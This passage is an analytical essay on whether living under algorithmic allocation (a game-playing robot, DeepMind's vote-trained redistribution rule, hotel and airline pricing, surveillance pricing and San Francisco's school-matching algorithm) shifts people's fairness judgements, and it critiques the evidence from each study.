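None of this shows that training an AI changed what anyone considered fair, because refusals can change while fairness judgements stay the same. Continued refusals don't show it either, since they could come from habit. WashU reports that the team did not ask participants about their motives or strategies.

A better test would measure both behaviour and judgement before and after the training. The experiment in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, which involved no AI, did this only for behaviour. Participants responded to unequal offers from a series of strangers before and after a learning phase, so the researchers could compare each person's later refusals with their earlier ones.

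Researchers could borrow the rating question from *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which studies how people judge divisions made by a person or by a language model. Participants rate each possible choice as socially appropriate or inappropriate, where "appropriate" means what most people agree is correct or ethical. This wording is closer to a fairness norm than to a private fairness judgement, so it would be best to also ask participants what they personally consider fair.

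### A robot that helps one player more

Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked people for fairness judgements at several points. Forty people played Space Invaders, a game about shooting alien spaceships, against a robot called Shutter. Another robot, Nao, could shoot aliens for either player, so it was in effect allocating help. Each game lasted two minutes, and participants earned an extra dollar for each game they won.

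In the opening game, Nao divided its help equally. In one of the next two games, it helped only one player for the first minute and both equally after that. In the other, it did the reverse. The order of these two games varied. Nao favoured half of the participants over Shutter, and Shutter over the other half. After each game, participants watched a video of it that stopped after 5, 60 and 119 seconds. At each stop, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that Nao's support towards them had been fair so far. They also rated the game as a whole.

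| Nao's help | After 5 seconds | After 60 seconds | After 119 seconds | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal in the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Unequal in the last minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

When Nao's help was equal throughout, ratings averaged 3.35 during the game and 3.48 for the game as a whole.

Ratings fell from 2.88 to 1.92 after an unfair first minute. After a minute of equal help, they were 2.22, which was not significantly different from either earlier rating. Claure and colleagues observe that perceptions did not seem to recover, although a study with 40 people could easily miss a partial recovery.

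This is some evidence that people don't quickly get used to unequal treatment. If they did so within a minute or two, their ratings should have risen again, and they should have judged the whole game less harshly afterwards.

But this is weak evidence about rules that people live with for months. Nao stopped being unfair after a minute, so the participants could not get used to lasting unfairness. They also had to consider everything up to the point where the video stopped. By the end of the game, one player had still received much more help in total, so even a participant with no complaint about the last minute had good reason to give a low rating.

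Self-interest does not seem to explain the ratings fully. During the games, the players Nao favoured did not rate its behaviour significantly higher than the others (p = 0.31). For whole games, their average rating was 2.45, against 1.96 for the others (p = 0.07). Among players who were not favoured, low fairness ratings correlated more strongly with finding Nao's decisions socially inappropriate (r = 0.80) than with believing that Nao had reduced their chances of winning (r = 0.62).

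The participants were less sure that a robot could be morally good or bad. On a questionnaire about trust, they marked 41 percent of the moral items as not applicable to Nao, compared with 5 percent of the items about its performance. If people don't hold a machine responsible the way they would a person, unfair treatment by a machine might also affect how they respond to unfair people.

### After an unfair AI, an unfair person

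Few experiments appear to expose people to an AI's allocations and then ask them to judge what is fair among humans. The strongest evidence that such allocations affect later judgments comes from *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), which reports four experiments with 2,425 participants in total. First, either an AI or a person gave each participant an unfair share of money or tasks. The participant then decided whether to give up some of their own reward to punish a different person, who had treated someone else unfairly.

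| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

In every experiment, people punished less often after dealing with an unfair AI, by between 7 and 13 percentage points. Punishment was much more common overall from Experiment 2a onwards, perhaps because the researchers added a fair player to the second game. Experiment 2a ran a year before ChatGPT's release and Experiment 2b a year after, so people's growing familiarity with AI does not seem to have mattered much. In Experiment 3, the effect carried over from an unfair allocation of time to a decision about rewards with real consequences.

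Zhang and colleagues argue that people blame an AI less than a person for the same unfair treatment, and so feel less need to punish injustice afterwards. In *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* (2025), Longoni, one of the researchers, describes people as becoming desensitised to injustice.

The comparison does not quite establish that, because every participant had been treated unfairly by either an AI or a person. An unfair person may have made participants angrier and more eager to punish than usual, while the AI may have left them much as they were. A group that started with a fair allocation, or with none, would help to separate these explanations. The experiments also measured willingness to punish rather than disapproval, so participants who let the unfair person off may have disapproved just as much as the others.

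Other studies have found conflicting results on whether people are more lenient towards an AI than towards a human. In four studies in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision considered it fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when it came from an AI. But in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants made choices that led to lower payoffs when they faced an AI than when they faced a human, in all five games tested, including the ultimatum game. The AI could be acting for another person, so participants may have been reacting to that person's decision to delegate as well as to the AI.

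If the carry-over is real and lasts, it could distort comparisons of behaviour before and after an allocation agent's launch. Suppose assistants refuse more low offers while they are training the agent, then become less inclined to punish unfair colleagues after the agent has given them poor bonuses for a year. An analyst who estimated their aversion to inequality, α, from this behaviour would get too high a figure at the start and perhaps too low a figure later. Their aversion would seem to have fallen sharply, even if they had called the same division fair all along.

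## A redistribution rule learned from human votes

Participants in the experiments on AI and fairness either supplied data for a rule or received its decisions. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) covers both roles. The team, most of it at the AI company DeepMind, used games played by thousands of people to train a neural network to divide money in a way people would vote for. New groups then played under the resulting rule and voted on it.

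### An investment game with unequal players

Four people play together for ten rounds. In every round, one "head" player receives 10 coins. The three "tail" players all receive the same amount, which is between 2 and 8 coins in some groups and 10 in others. The head player is chosen at random. Each player puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the four players.

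Koster and colleagues compared their learned rule with three simple ones:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same amount.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule gives out shares in proportion to the fraction of her own coins that each player put in.

Suppose the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and each puts in 2. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8, and the first two rules give everyone 3.2. But the head player has put in only a fifth of her coins, while the others have put in all of theirs. The liberal egalitarian rule therefore gives her 0.8 coins and each of the others 4.

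The rules also affect how much there is to divide. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she puts in, so she ends up with more if she keeps her coins and lets others contribute. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell from round to round under this rule and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players learned to contribute more when they had few coins, but head players did not, perhaps because they would do better to keep their money. In the example, if the head player put in all 10 coins, the fund would grow to 25.6 and she would get back a quarter of it, or 6.4.

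### Training on simulated votes

Training the network on live players would have been slow and expensive, so the team first built virtual players. These were neural networks that learned from pilot games to predict how many coins a person would put in next. For the votes, Koster and colleagues used a formula. A virtual player chooses rule A over rule B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4(x_A − x_B)))

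Here x_A and x_B are the player's total payouts from the fund under each rule, divided by the number of coins she receives per round. If x_A is larger by 1, she votes for A about 80 percent of the time. A tail player who receives 2 coins a round needs 2 extra coins over the whole game to reach that difference, while the head player needs 10. Moving a coin from the head player to a tail player therefore tends to win more votes than it loses.

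The team chose this formula because relative payouts best predicted real votes in the pilot games. It has no term for fairness or for what other players get, so the learned rule reflects views about fairness only to the extent that votes do. Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, stresses in a University of Exeter news release (2022) that the AI found its policies only by learning to maximise human votes. During training, though, the formula predicted those votes, and it gave extra weight to each coin paid to a player who had little.

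The network set the shares based on what each player had received and contributed in the current round. It trained on millions of simulated games against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other conventional rules in a simulated tournament.

The learned rule also pays players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. In the example, the head player would get close to nothing instead of 0.8 coins, leaving almost 4.3 for each of the others. These figures are rough because the network doesn't follow a simple formula.

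### How people voted

In the main experiment, each group first played ten rounds with equal division, then ten under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in either order. The players knew the two rules only as "referees" and had to learn from experience how each one worked. They then voted on which referee they wanted for four more paid rounds. Each referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

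The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) gives the votes for each set of starting coins. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the learned rule over each rival rule, with the virtual players' percentage in brackets.

| Coins per round | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
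| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8 (60.5) | 62.2 (60.6) | 43.5 (51.3) |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3 (61.7) | 66.7 (54.6) | 51.8 (51.0) |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8 (64.4) | 58.3 (53.0) | 58.2 (51.6) |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8 (64.2) | 57.5 (52.3) | 51.1 (51.5) |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7 (67.5) | 59.8 (52.1) | 64.5 (51.9) |
| All votes | 513 of 776 (66.1%) | 450 of 740 (60.8%) | 951 of 1,768 (53.8%) |

The published article gives the last total as 951 of 1,744, or 54.5 percent, but the preprint's counts add up to 1,768. By either count, the learned rule won a majority of votes against each of the three rival rules. In the most unequal groups, however, 56.5 percent preferred the liberal egalitarian rule.

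When everyone has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, so the 59.8 and 64.5 percent in the bottom row come from the same contest with different people. Gaps of about five points elsewhere in the table may therefore mean little.

The virtual players correctly identified the liberal egalitarian rule as the toughest rival. But they predicted a narrow win of 51 or 52 percent against it for every set of starting coins, while the human vote ranged from 43.5 to 64.5 percent. They were better at predicting which rule would win overall than which groups would like it.

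Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal coins, this rule paid mostly the tail players. Head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of 736 people, 421 (57.2 percent) preferred the original learned rule. In another test, 61 people trained for up to an hour as referees and earned two pounds for each vote they won. About 62 percent of the players they served preferred the learned rule to the referees' decisions.

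### Retraining on newcomers

Some of the training data came from people who had played under earlier versions of the learned rule, which created a feedback loop. But Koster and colleagues tried to keep anyone from taking part twice, and they did not refit the final version to data from the people who had played under it.

If designers collect each round of data from newcomers, those people all react to the current rule from their original view, as in Case A of the formal model. The loop would then look safe even if people who lived under one version of the rule after another would carry their views forward, as in Case B, where an early mistake can become permanent.

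*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) documented such a loop in more detail. The researchers began with an untrained rule and ran seven rounds of data collection and retraining. In each round, new groups played under the latest version, and 1,656 people took part in all. Models of the players built in early rounds predicted play less and less accurately as the rounds went on. In predicting fourth-round contributions, the second model had a normalised error of 23.3 percent and the third 13.8 percent.

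Balaguer and colleagues conclude that people behaved differently as the rule changed. That is likely, but each later model had also learned from more data, and the benchmark for each round was a model trained partly on that round's games. Testing an early version of the rule again with a new group would have shown more clearly how much the rule itself mattered.

The rule became harsher on free riders as training went on. When tail players had 8 coins and put in only 2, a head player who put in nothing got about 17 percent of the fund under the fourth version of the rule and 6.1 percent under the seventh. The final version won 54.3 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06).

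In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), players' strategies evolve with their payoffs while a planner learns how to redistribute resources. A similar model of fairness judgements would need data on how those judgements change, which neither voting study collected.

### What a vote measures

A player may vote for a referee because of what she earned, how the game went or what she thinks of the rule. After voting in the experiments by Koster and colleagues, players answered questions such as which referee would be fairer and which would be better for them personally. A player's belief that a referee would leave her better off was by far the best predictor of her vote. Calling a referee fairer also predicted votes, but players answered after voting, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

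When players chose between the learned rule and either the libertarian or the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule got more votes than their payouts and their groups' contributions would predict. This is the best sign in the data that people liked something about the rule itself, though it doesn't show what they liked.

A player's experience also depends on the other players, since three strangers who contribute nothing can make any rule look bad. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer and colleagues trained their voting model on votes from groups that had played two games under exactly the same rule. Each group voted for the game it preferred, so the votes could only reflect how the games had gone.

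The two-thirds majority against the strict egalitarian rule is ambiguous for a similar reason. Contributions tend to fall under that rule, so a player who considers equal shares fair could still vote against the rule because it left her with little money.

Players had also started with ten rounds of equal division, and the screens presented each referee's decision as a change to an equal split. Koster and colleagues ran extra sessions that added a game under the libertarian rule before the referees appeared, and report that people still preferred the learned rule, so the opening rounds are less likely to have decided the vote. The extra sessions don't establish whether those rounds, or the referees, changed what players considered fair.

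### Cooperation over repeated games

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained another network in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), to maximise players' total earnings instead of votes. Four players depend on a pool that starts at 200 units and can never hold more than that. In each round the rule hands out units, the players return as many as they like, and what they return grows by 40 percent. The game ends early if the pool is empty.

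Under equal sharing, only 5 percent of games lasted all 40 rounds. When each player's share was proportional to what she had just returned, 60 percent of games lasted, but never with all four players still active, because anyone who returned nothing once got nothing from then on. Under the learned rule, 65 percent of games lasted, and just over half of those still had all four players active. The learned rule typically cut off people who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer.

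To see whether this cooperation would last, Koster and colleagues had each of 80 groups play three games in a row, about 80 rounds in total. They had first retrained the network, using virtual players fitted partly to people who had played under its first version. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained network and fell under the proportional rule. People therefore kept cooperating as they got used to the learned rule, perhaps because they had found that cooperating earned them more. But each group kept the same rule throughout, so the experiment can't show whether cooperation would continue after the rule changed.

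The team also wrote a simple rule that imitated the network. It hands out units roughly in proportion to what people have returned until the pool is nearly full, and then moves towards equal shares. The weight on equal shares is (R/200)^22, where R is the size of the pool, so it is about 10 percent at 180 units, 32 percent at 190 and 100 percent at 200. Simulations with the virtual players accurately predicted how real groups would do under this rule, although the players' training data included no games played under it.

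The retrained network produced higher earnings than the simple rule, but also more inequality. Players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. People may therefore not consider the rule that makes them richer to be the fairer one. However, the experimenters had explained to players how the simple rule worked, but told them only that the network was meant to make everyone as much money as possible. This difference in explanation may have affected the fairness judgements as much as the rules themselves did.

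### A majority after half an hour

There are good reasons to take the votes seriously. People tried both rules with their own earnings at stake, and majorities chose the learned one over equal shares, payment by contribution and trained human referees. Few fitted rules have been tested this way; the kidney weights of Freedman and colleagues, for example, have not. The voters also saw how each rule affected other people's willingness to contribute, which a survey about imaginary divisions would not show. Koster and colleagues propose using their method to develop policies, and elected representatives would still decide whether to adopt them.

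But a session lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, and the vote decided which referee would return for four more rounds. It didn't measure the norms people brought with them or the views they would hold after a year under the rule. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to the name "Democratic AI" and describes the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. The votes are reasonable evidence that people would accept the rule at launch, but they can't show that acceptance would last. This limitation would matter more for the auctions and tax policies that *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) discusses, since people live under a tax for years.

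Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could use such a method against a minority. The head player in their game had some protection, because if a rule took too much from her, she withheld her contributions and the rule lost other players' votes. Patients waiting for a kidney lack this protection because they have nothing comparable to withhold.

The votes would have been far more informative if the experimenters had asked players a few questions before the first round. They could have asked each player how to divide the 12.8 coins in the earlier example fairly, and what division she expected, then repeated both questions after each referee and again some weeks later. Half of the groups played under the learned rule first and half under its rival, so the experimenters could have compared the two halves' answers after the first referee without adding a separate comparison group.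 If players' answers had moved towards whichever rule they had just played under, the vote would partly reflect the rule's influence. If most players had described something like the learned rule before playing under it, the majority would be much better evidence that the rule matched views they already held.

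## Algorithmic prices and school assignment in public use

The players who voted on the redistribution rule had ten rounds of experience with it. Airline passengers and hotel guests have dealt with automated pricing for decades and seem to have got used to it, at least in part. San Francisco's families began applying for school places through a matching algorithm in 2011, and the school board voted in 2018 to replace it.

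Neither system used a rule fitted to people's fairness judgements, since airlines and hotels pursue revenue and the school district had its own goals. These cases can therefore show how people respond to years of automated allocation, but not whether a fitted rule would keep matching those judgements.

### Different prices for the same seat

Revenue management, also called yield management, means deciding how many seats or hotel rooms to sell at each price. An airline earns nothing from a seat that is empty when the plane leaves, so it has reason to sell some seats cheaply. But every cheap seat sold early might have gone to a late customer willing to pay the full fare. Firms therefore attach conditions to the low prices, which the industry calls rate fences, so that people who would pay more don't all buy the cheap seats. One such condition is booking a month ahead.

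For *Perceived Fairness of Yield Management* (1994), Kimes asked travellers what they thought of such practices. In late 1992 she distributed about 500 questionnaires in guest rooms at a hotel in Ithaca, New York, and got 118 back. Half the questionnaires described an airline and half a hotel. Guests rated each practice from 1 (highly acceptable) to 7 (highly unacceptable). Kimes and Breffni Noone repeated five of the questions at the same hotel in the autumn of 2001 and received 65 replies. The table gives the average scores. A dash marks questions on which airlines and hotels scored about the same.

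| Practice | Airlines, 1992 | Hotels, 1992 | All, 1992 | All, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises 10% in the last three days, and the firm advertises this | 3.0 | 4.29 | 3.67 | 2.9 |
| The same rise, but the firm tells nobody | – | – | 5.72 | 5.5 |
| Only customers who push for a discount get one | – | – | 6.45 | 5.9 |
| The firm advertises a special rate but gives it only to those who ask | 6.72 | 6.03 | 6.36 | 6.1 |
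| Two customers discover that the one who booked earlier paid 20% less | 2.78 | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.1 |

In 1992, travellers found an advertised late-booking charge more acceptable from an airline than from a hotel. The gap was wider for a discounted, non-refundable booking that customers could reschedule, which scored 2.32 for airlines and 4.29 for hotels (lower scores mean more acceptable). Kimes attributes the difference to passengers' experience with such fares. "They may not view the practices as just, but they view them as usual," she writes. She also notes that airlines have fewer competitors and charge more, so familiarity isn't the only possible reason.

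Exposure did not make passengers accept every restriction, however. People objected more strongly to a no-refund policy with nothing in return from airlines (6.92) than from hotels (6.05). Passengers may have learned to expect a discount from airlines in exchange for a restriction. This fits the idea that people judge a deal against a familiar reference transaction, so familiarity can make the usual terms look better and some departures from them look worse.

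### Did acceptance grow?

Between 1992 and 2001, the advertised late-booking charge and the discount for pushy customers became significantly more acceptable, although the discount still scored 5.9 out of 7. The other three scores hardly changed. Kimes and Noone also found no significant differences between airlines and hotels in 2001, and suggest that customers may have got used to variable prices in hotels too.

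The evidence for this is thin. The two surveys reached different guests, so nobody knows whether any individual's view changed. About 60 percent of the first group did not pay for their own business travel, and a different mix of guests in 2001 could have lowered the scores even if nobody had become used to the practice. The second survey also took place at an unusual time for travellers, just after the attacks of 11 September. It included a slightly larger proportion of airline questionnaires, but that accounts for only about 0.1 of the 0.8-point fall on the first question.

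Whether the gap between industries disappeared is even less certain, because only 38 people answered about airlines in 2001 and 27 about hotels. Answers varied so much that a survey this small would more than half the time have missed a gap like the one found in 1992 for the case of two customers who compare prices. The summary of the repeat survey also lists the unrequested special rate as more acceptable for airlines than for hotels, but the original averages show the opposite.

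Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. *The Moderating Role of Familiarity in Fairness Perceptions of Revenue Management Pricing* (Wirtz and Kimes, 2007) reports two. When respondents were less familiar with a pricing practice, their fairness ratings depended strongly on how the firm framed the price and on whether they personally gained or lost from it. When they were very familiar with it, neither factor made a significant difference.

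That result suggests that the views of winners and losers can converge as a practice becomes familiar. It doesn't necessarily mean that familiar practices seem fairer overall, because the losers could have become more content or the winners less enthusiastic. If views of an allocation agent converged in the same way, people who got small shares might complain in a survey soon after launch but rate the rule much as everyone else did in a later one.

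"Familiarity" can also mean knowing how a system works, which a person can learn in a minute. In 2010, Wayne Taylor and Kimes gave hotel-pricing scenarios to a balanced national sample of 812 people. According to Hospitality Technology's *Can Direct Hotel Room Pricing Policy Explanations Strengthen Guest Loyalty?*, familiarity was the largest factor in their fairness ratings, and the hotel's market class had no effect. Hotel Executive's *Cornell Study Finds Guests Want to Know Hotels' Rate Rules* shows that this meant familiarity with the rate rules. The finding therefore supports explaining a rule at least as much as waiting for people to get used to it.

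Both articles distinguish acceptance from fairness. Hospitality Technology dates the growing acceptance of variable room rates mainly to the 1990s, but adds that guests who accept a practice may still not consider it fair. Kimes writes in Hotel Executive that researchers know guests accept changing rates but don't know when guests consider the changes fair. An acceptability score of 2.9 could therefore reflect a fairness expectation ("this is how hotels work") more than a fairness judgement.

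Other surveys find that experience and approval are correlated, but don't show which comes first. Heo and Lee (2011), in *Influences of consumer characteristics on fairness perceptions of revenue management pricing*, surveyed 962 university respondents and found that frequent hotel guests were more likely to call revenue management pricing fair. But people who dislike this pricing may stay in hotels less. Younger and more educated respondents were also more favourable, and staying in hotels can't have caused their age or education.

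*Perceived fairness of revenue management practices in casual and fine-dining restaurants* also links greater familiarity to higher fairness ratings. Customers accepted higher prices on certain days of the week, but accepted non-refundable reservation fees only for fine dining. EHL Insights, a hospitality publication, reports that restaurant customers in another study rejected most of the practices, and suggests that acceptance may take time, as it did in hotels. But Rice, Fennell and Kuo (2016), in *How fitting! The influence of fence-context fit on price discrimination fairness*, find that familiarity does not always have the same effect on fairness judgements, so the history of hotels may be a poor guide to other businesses.

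### Surge prices and personal prices

Ride-hailing apps raise fares when passengers want more rides than nearby drivers can provide. Airlines similarly charge more in summer, but people may judge the two practices differently. *Why We Are Triggered by Dynamic Article* (Smith School of Business) describes holidaymakers who mostly accept high-season prices as fair because they know demand is high. The same people may feel cheated if a burger costs more during the lunch rush. A surge fare in a downpour is much like the raised price of snow shovels in the survey by Kahneman and colleagues, since people pay more just when they need the service and get nothing extra for it.

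A second objection is that firms may base prices on the individual customer as well as on demand. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses personal data such as browsing history or location to offer people different prices for the same thing. Lawmakers in several American states and cities have recently acted against it. New York State already required firms to disclose the practice, and in June 2026 its legislature passed a ban, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*. On 12 November the New York City Council passed a similar ban. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) reported that, by late November, the governor had not signed the state bill and the mayor had said he would sign the city's.

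New York's city council voted 44 to 5 for a ban on surveillance pricing, Wilkins reports in *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. Wilkins quotes the city's consumer protection commissioner as saying that consumers loathe the practice. The council's case included an investigation that found price differences of up to 23 percent on a grocery delivery platform, and a claim that a ride-hailing app charges more when a customer's phone battery is low. The council says the battery claim comes from one economist who used to work for the company.

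Votes and officials' statements show that the practice has determined opponents and that few politicians want to defend it. They are much weaker evidence of public opinion, and they don't show whether anyone's view has changed, because people may have disliked the idea when they first heard of it.

Secrecy may explain part of the contrast with airlines. In *Governor Hochul*, an opinion piece in the Bronx Times, the state bill's sponsors describe two people who put the same items in their online carts at the same moment. One pays more, and neither knows why. Airline passengers have seen for years that early bookers pay less, and can plan around it. A shopper who never learns that her price was personal can't get used to personal pricing, however long it has been in use.

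The city's bill allows some price differences. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz list the exceptions, which include loyalty programmes that customers knowingly join and discounts for veterans, teachers or older people. Customers must say that they belong to such a group, and the business may not infer it. Fox Rothschild's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) adds that a business must offer a permitted discount to everyone who meets its published conditions. These conditions work much like rate fences, since customers can see them and know whether they qualify.

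The bill also excludes some location data from its definition of personal data when a company uses it to measure supply and demand. That seems to allow ordinary surge fares. If so, lawmakers distinguish between charging everyone more when rides are scarce and charging one person more because of what the company knows about her.

Disclosure laws could eventually show whether shoppers get used to hidden pricing or become angrier once it is disclosed. Connecticut will ban surveillance pricing by retail sellers and delivery services from July 2027, with exceptions, and other businesses that use it online will generally have to add a label. The label, quoted in National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, reads "This price was increased using your personal data". A study of hotel prices, *Impact of information on customer fairness perceptions of hotel revenue management*, suggests that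 the label won't make the prices seem fairer. The 120 travellers in the study gave higher fairness ratings when they had fairly complete information about the pricing rules, but not when they learned only that rates varied. A New York City bill would go further by letting customers ask which data affected a price and how.

### What San Francisco's algorithm guaranteed

San Francisco's neighbourhoods have long been segregated, and so were the schools when children attended the nearest one. The district had used school choice for decades to counter this. In 2011 it adopted a matching algorithm, with the stated aims of reducing racial isolation, giving children equitable access to opportunities and making the process transparent. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, examined why it failed.

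Families could rank as many of the district's schools as they liked. Each elementary school gave priority first to siblings of its pupils and then to children from areas where schools had the lowest test scores. Children who lived near the school also had some priority. A lottery only broke ties between children with the same priority.

The district used a version of the Top Trading Cycles algorithm. In its basic form, it links each child to her favourite school that still has a seat, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. Wherever the links form a loop, the children in it get the schools they want, and the process repeats with everyone else.

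Suppose schools A and B each have one seat. Ana has the highest priority at A but prefers B, and Ben has the highest priority at B but prefers A. The algorithm lets them trade. Cal also wants A, where his priority is lower than Ana's but higher than Ben's, and he doesn't get in.

Economists can prove that under this method, no child can get a better school without another getting a worse one, and no family can gain by misstating its preferences. But the method doesn't guarantee what economists call stability, which would rule out Cal's situation. His parents could reasonably ask what a priority is worth if a child below him gets the seat. A correct explanation of the algorithm would answer their question, but it might not make the result seem fair to them.

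### What families found

Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents by telephone in 2020 and studied 128 Reddit posts by 83 people. They also analysed the applications of 4,594 children who were due to start kindergarten in 2017. Twelve of the interviewed parents filled in a questionnaire. All 12 lived in a household where someone had a university degree, only one reported a low income, and none identified as Black. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about many of the families the system was meant to help.

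None of the parents felt they clearly understood how the algorithm worked. Parents called it "the lottery", and many believed it was mostly or entirely random. Some advised listing as many schools as possible, while others claimed that listing only two gave a better chance of getting one of them. The mathematical guarantee made such tactics pointless, but it couldn't reassure people who didn't know about it or didn't believe it.

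Parents who disliked their assignment could enter further rounds, but some got the same school each time without an explanation. On Reddit, parents recommended visiting the enrolment office repeatedly, staying on waiting lists into the first days of term, or leaving public schools. These options take time or money. Suspicion that better-off families were getting round the system made trust even harder to restore.

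Application records only weakly support that suspicion. Families with priority for low-scoring areas ranked 5.5 schools on average, and other families ranked 11.6. Robertson and colleagues suggest that longer lists may reflect more strategic behaviour among the better-off, but a family that honestly ranks every school it would accept also produces a long list. Children with the priority had little need for a long list, since 96 percent got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of the others.

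Although 96 percent of disadvantaged children were assigned their first choice, they still enrolled in schools where, on average, 45 percent of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57 percent at the schools other children attended. A family without a car may not be able to use a place across the city, even if the algorithm would readily assign them one.

In December 2018, the school board voted to stop using the algorithm and design a new system. It had found that segregation had increased since 2011 and that many parents were dissatisfied. Robertson and Salehi explain in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) that the district traced the problem largely to families' preferences, which were segregated by race and income. An algorithm that satisfies such preferences efficiently tends to reproduce the segregation.

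Families were still using the system in 2020, after the vote, while the district worked on a replacement. The district had also committed to publishing better information about schools in several languages.

The people who complained did not all want the same alternative. Parents near popular schools increasingly wanted a return to neighbourhood assignment. But 54 percent of kindergarten applicants for 2013–14 did not list their local school, and many of them would have been worse off under that change.

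The study does not show that using the algorithm changed anyone's idea of a fair school system, so it does not establish that the algorithm was self-defeating. Nobody measured parents' fairness judgements before 2011. The district's own goals had stayed the same for decades, and the board rejected the algorithm partly because it failed to meet them. Many parents may similarly have wanted a predictable place near home all along. If so, the algorithm failed to give them what they already wanted, and refitting its priorities to later complaints would mistake an old disagreement for a change in views that the algorithm caused.

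### Conditions for acceptance and backlash

The evidence best supports the idea that people find a rule fairer when they can see the reason for it. In Kimes's first survey, guests rated the same late-booking charge 3.67 when the firm advertised it and 5.72 when it did not, with lower scores meaning fairer. Each guest answered both questions, which may have exaggerated the contrast, but the study of 120 travellers also found that fuller information raised fairness ratings. San Francisco's school-assignment procedure was explicit, but parents did not understand it. A reason probably has to be clear to the person it affects, as "you booked late" is, though neither pricing study compared simple explanations with difficult ones.

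Pricing research also covers comparisons between winners and losers. In *The impact of hotel pricing policies on perceived fairness and satisfaction*, 240 travellers at an airport rated fairness differently depending on whether they had done better, worse or the same by comparison. But Kimes's guests were fairly relaxed about the two customers who discovered a 20 percent difference, perhaps because the one who paid less had booked a month ahead. Wirtz and Kimes also found that being on the losing side had no significant effect for respondents who knew a practice well.

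San Francisco's parents had many chances to compare their children's school assignments. Children in some neighbourhoods were spread across all 72 elementary programmes, and parents exchanged stories online. These comparisons could plausibly have turned disappointment into a revolt, but this is conjecture because nobody studied similar parents who couldn't compare assignments.

The effect of being able to leave is conjecture for both hotel prices and school assignment. Kimes warns that a hotel guest who feels cheated can easily go elsewhere, which is harder for an airline passenger. Hotel guests may therefore protest less, but that doesn't mean they find the prices fair. In San Francisco, wealthier families could pay for private school, while others could only appeal or complain. No study here varied people's ability to leave, so the evidence can't show whether having that option makes people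 object less or only removes those who object from the data.

A known earlier rule probably matters too, since people need something to compare a new rule with. The research on reference transactions supports this for prices. For schools, the parents' demand for neighbourhood assignment is some evidence, but the district had used other systems of choice for decades before 2011. The parents may have taken their standard from an older rule, from other cities or from the wish for a school nearby. A designer therefore can't assume people will judge a new rule against the one it replaced.

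How often people encounter a rule may matter as much as any of these conditions, though this is also a guess. A business traveller sees hundreds of prices and can learn what to expect. A family applies for kindergarten once per child, with far more at stake, and the next year's applicants are new parents who have only heard stories about the process. An agent that divides a monthly bonus might therefore gain acceptance through repetition, whereas one that allocates school places or kidneys would almost always deal with people who are new to the rule.

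## Habituation or reflective endorsement

Suppose an agent that divides a monthly bonus has given assistants 25 percent for a year. In a survey, most of them now call 25 percent fair, although most said 50 before the agent was introduced. The change could be habituation, meaning that they came to accept the rule through exposure alone, without weighing reasons for it. It could also be reflective endorsement, meaning that they compared the rule with alternatives, found the case for it convincing, and would still accept it if they learned how their view arose. The survey answer is the same in both cases, but it supports the rule much better if the assistants endorsed it on reflection.

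### Sour grapes

In a fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published 1983) to challenge utilitarians who judge an allocation by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, nobody loses anything if the fox goes without grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he rejects them only because he thinks he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

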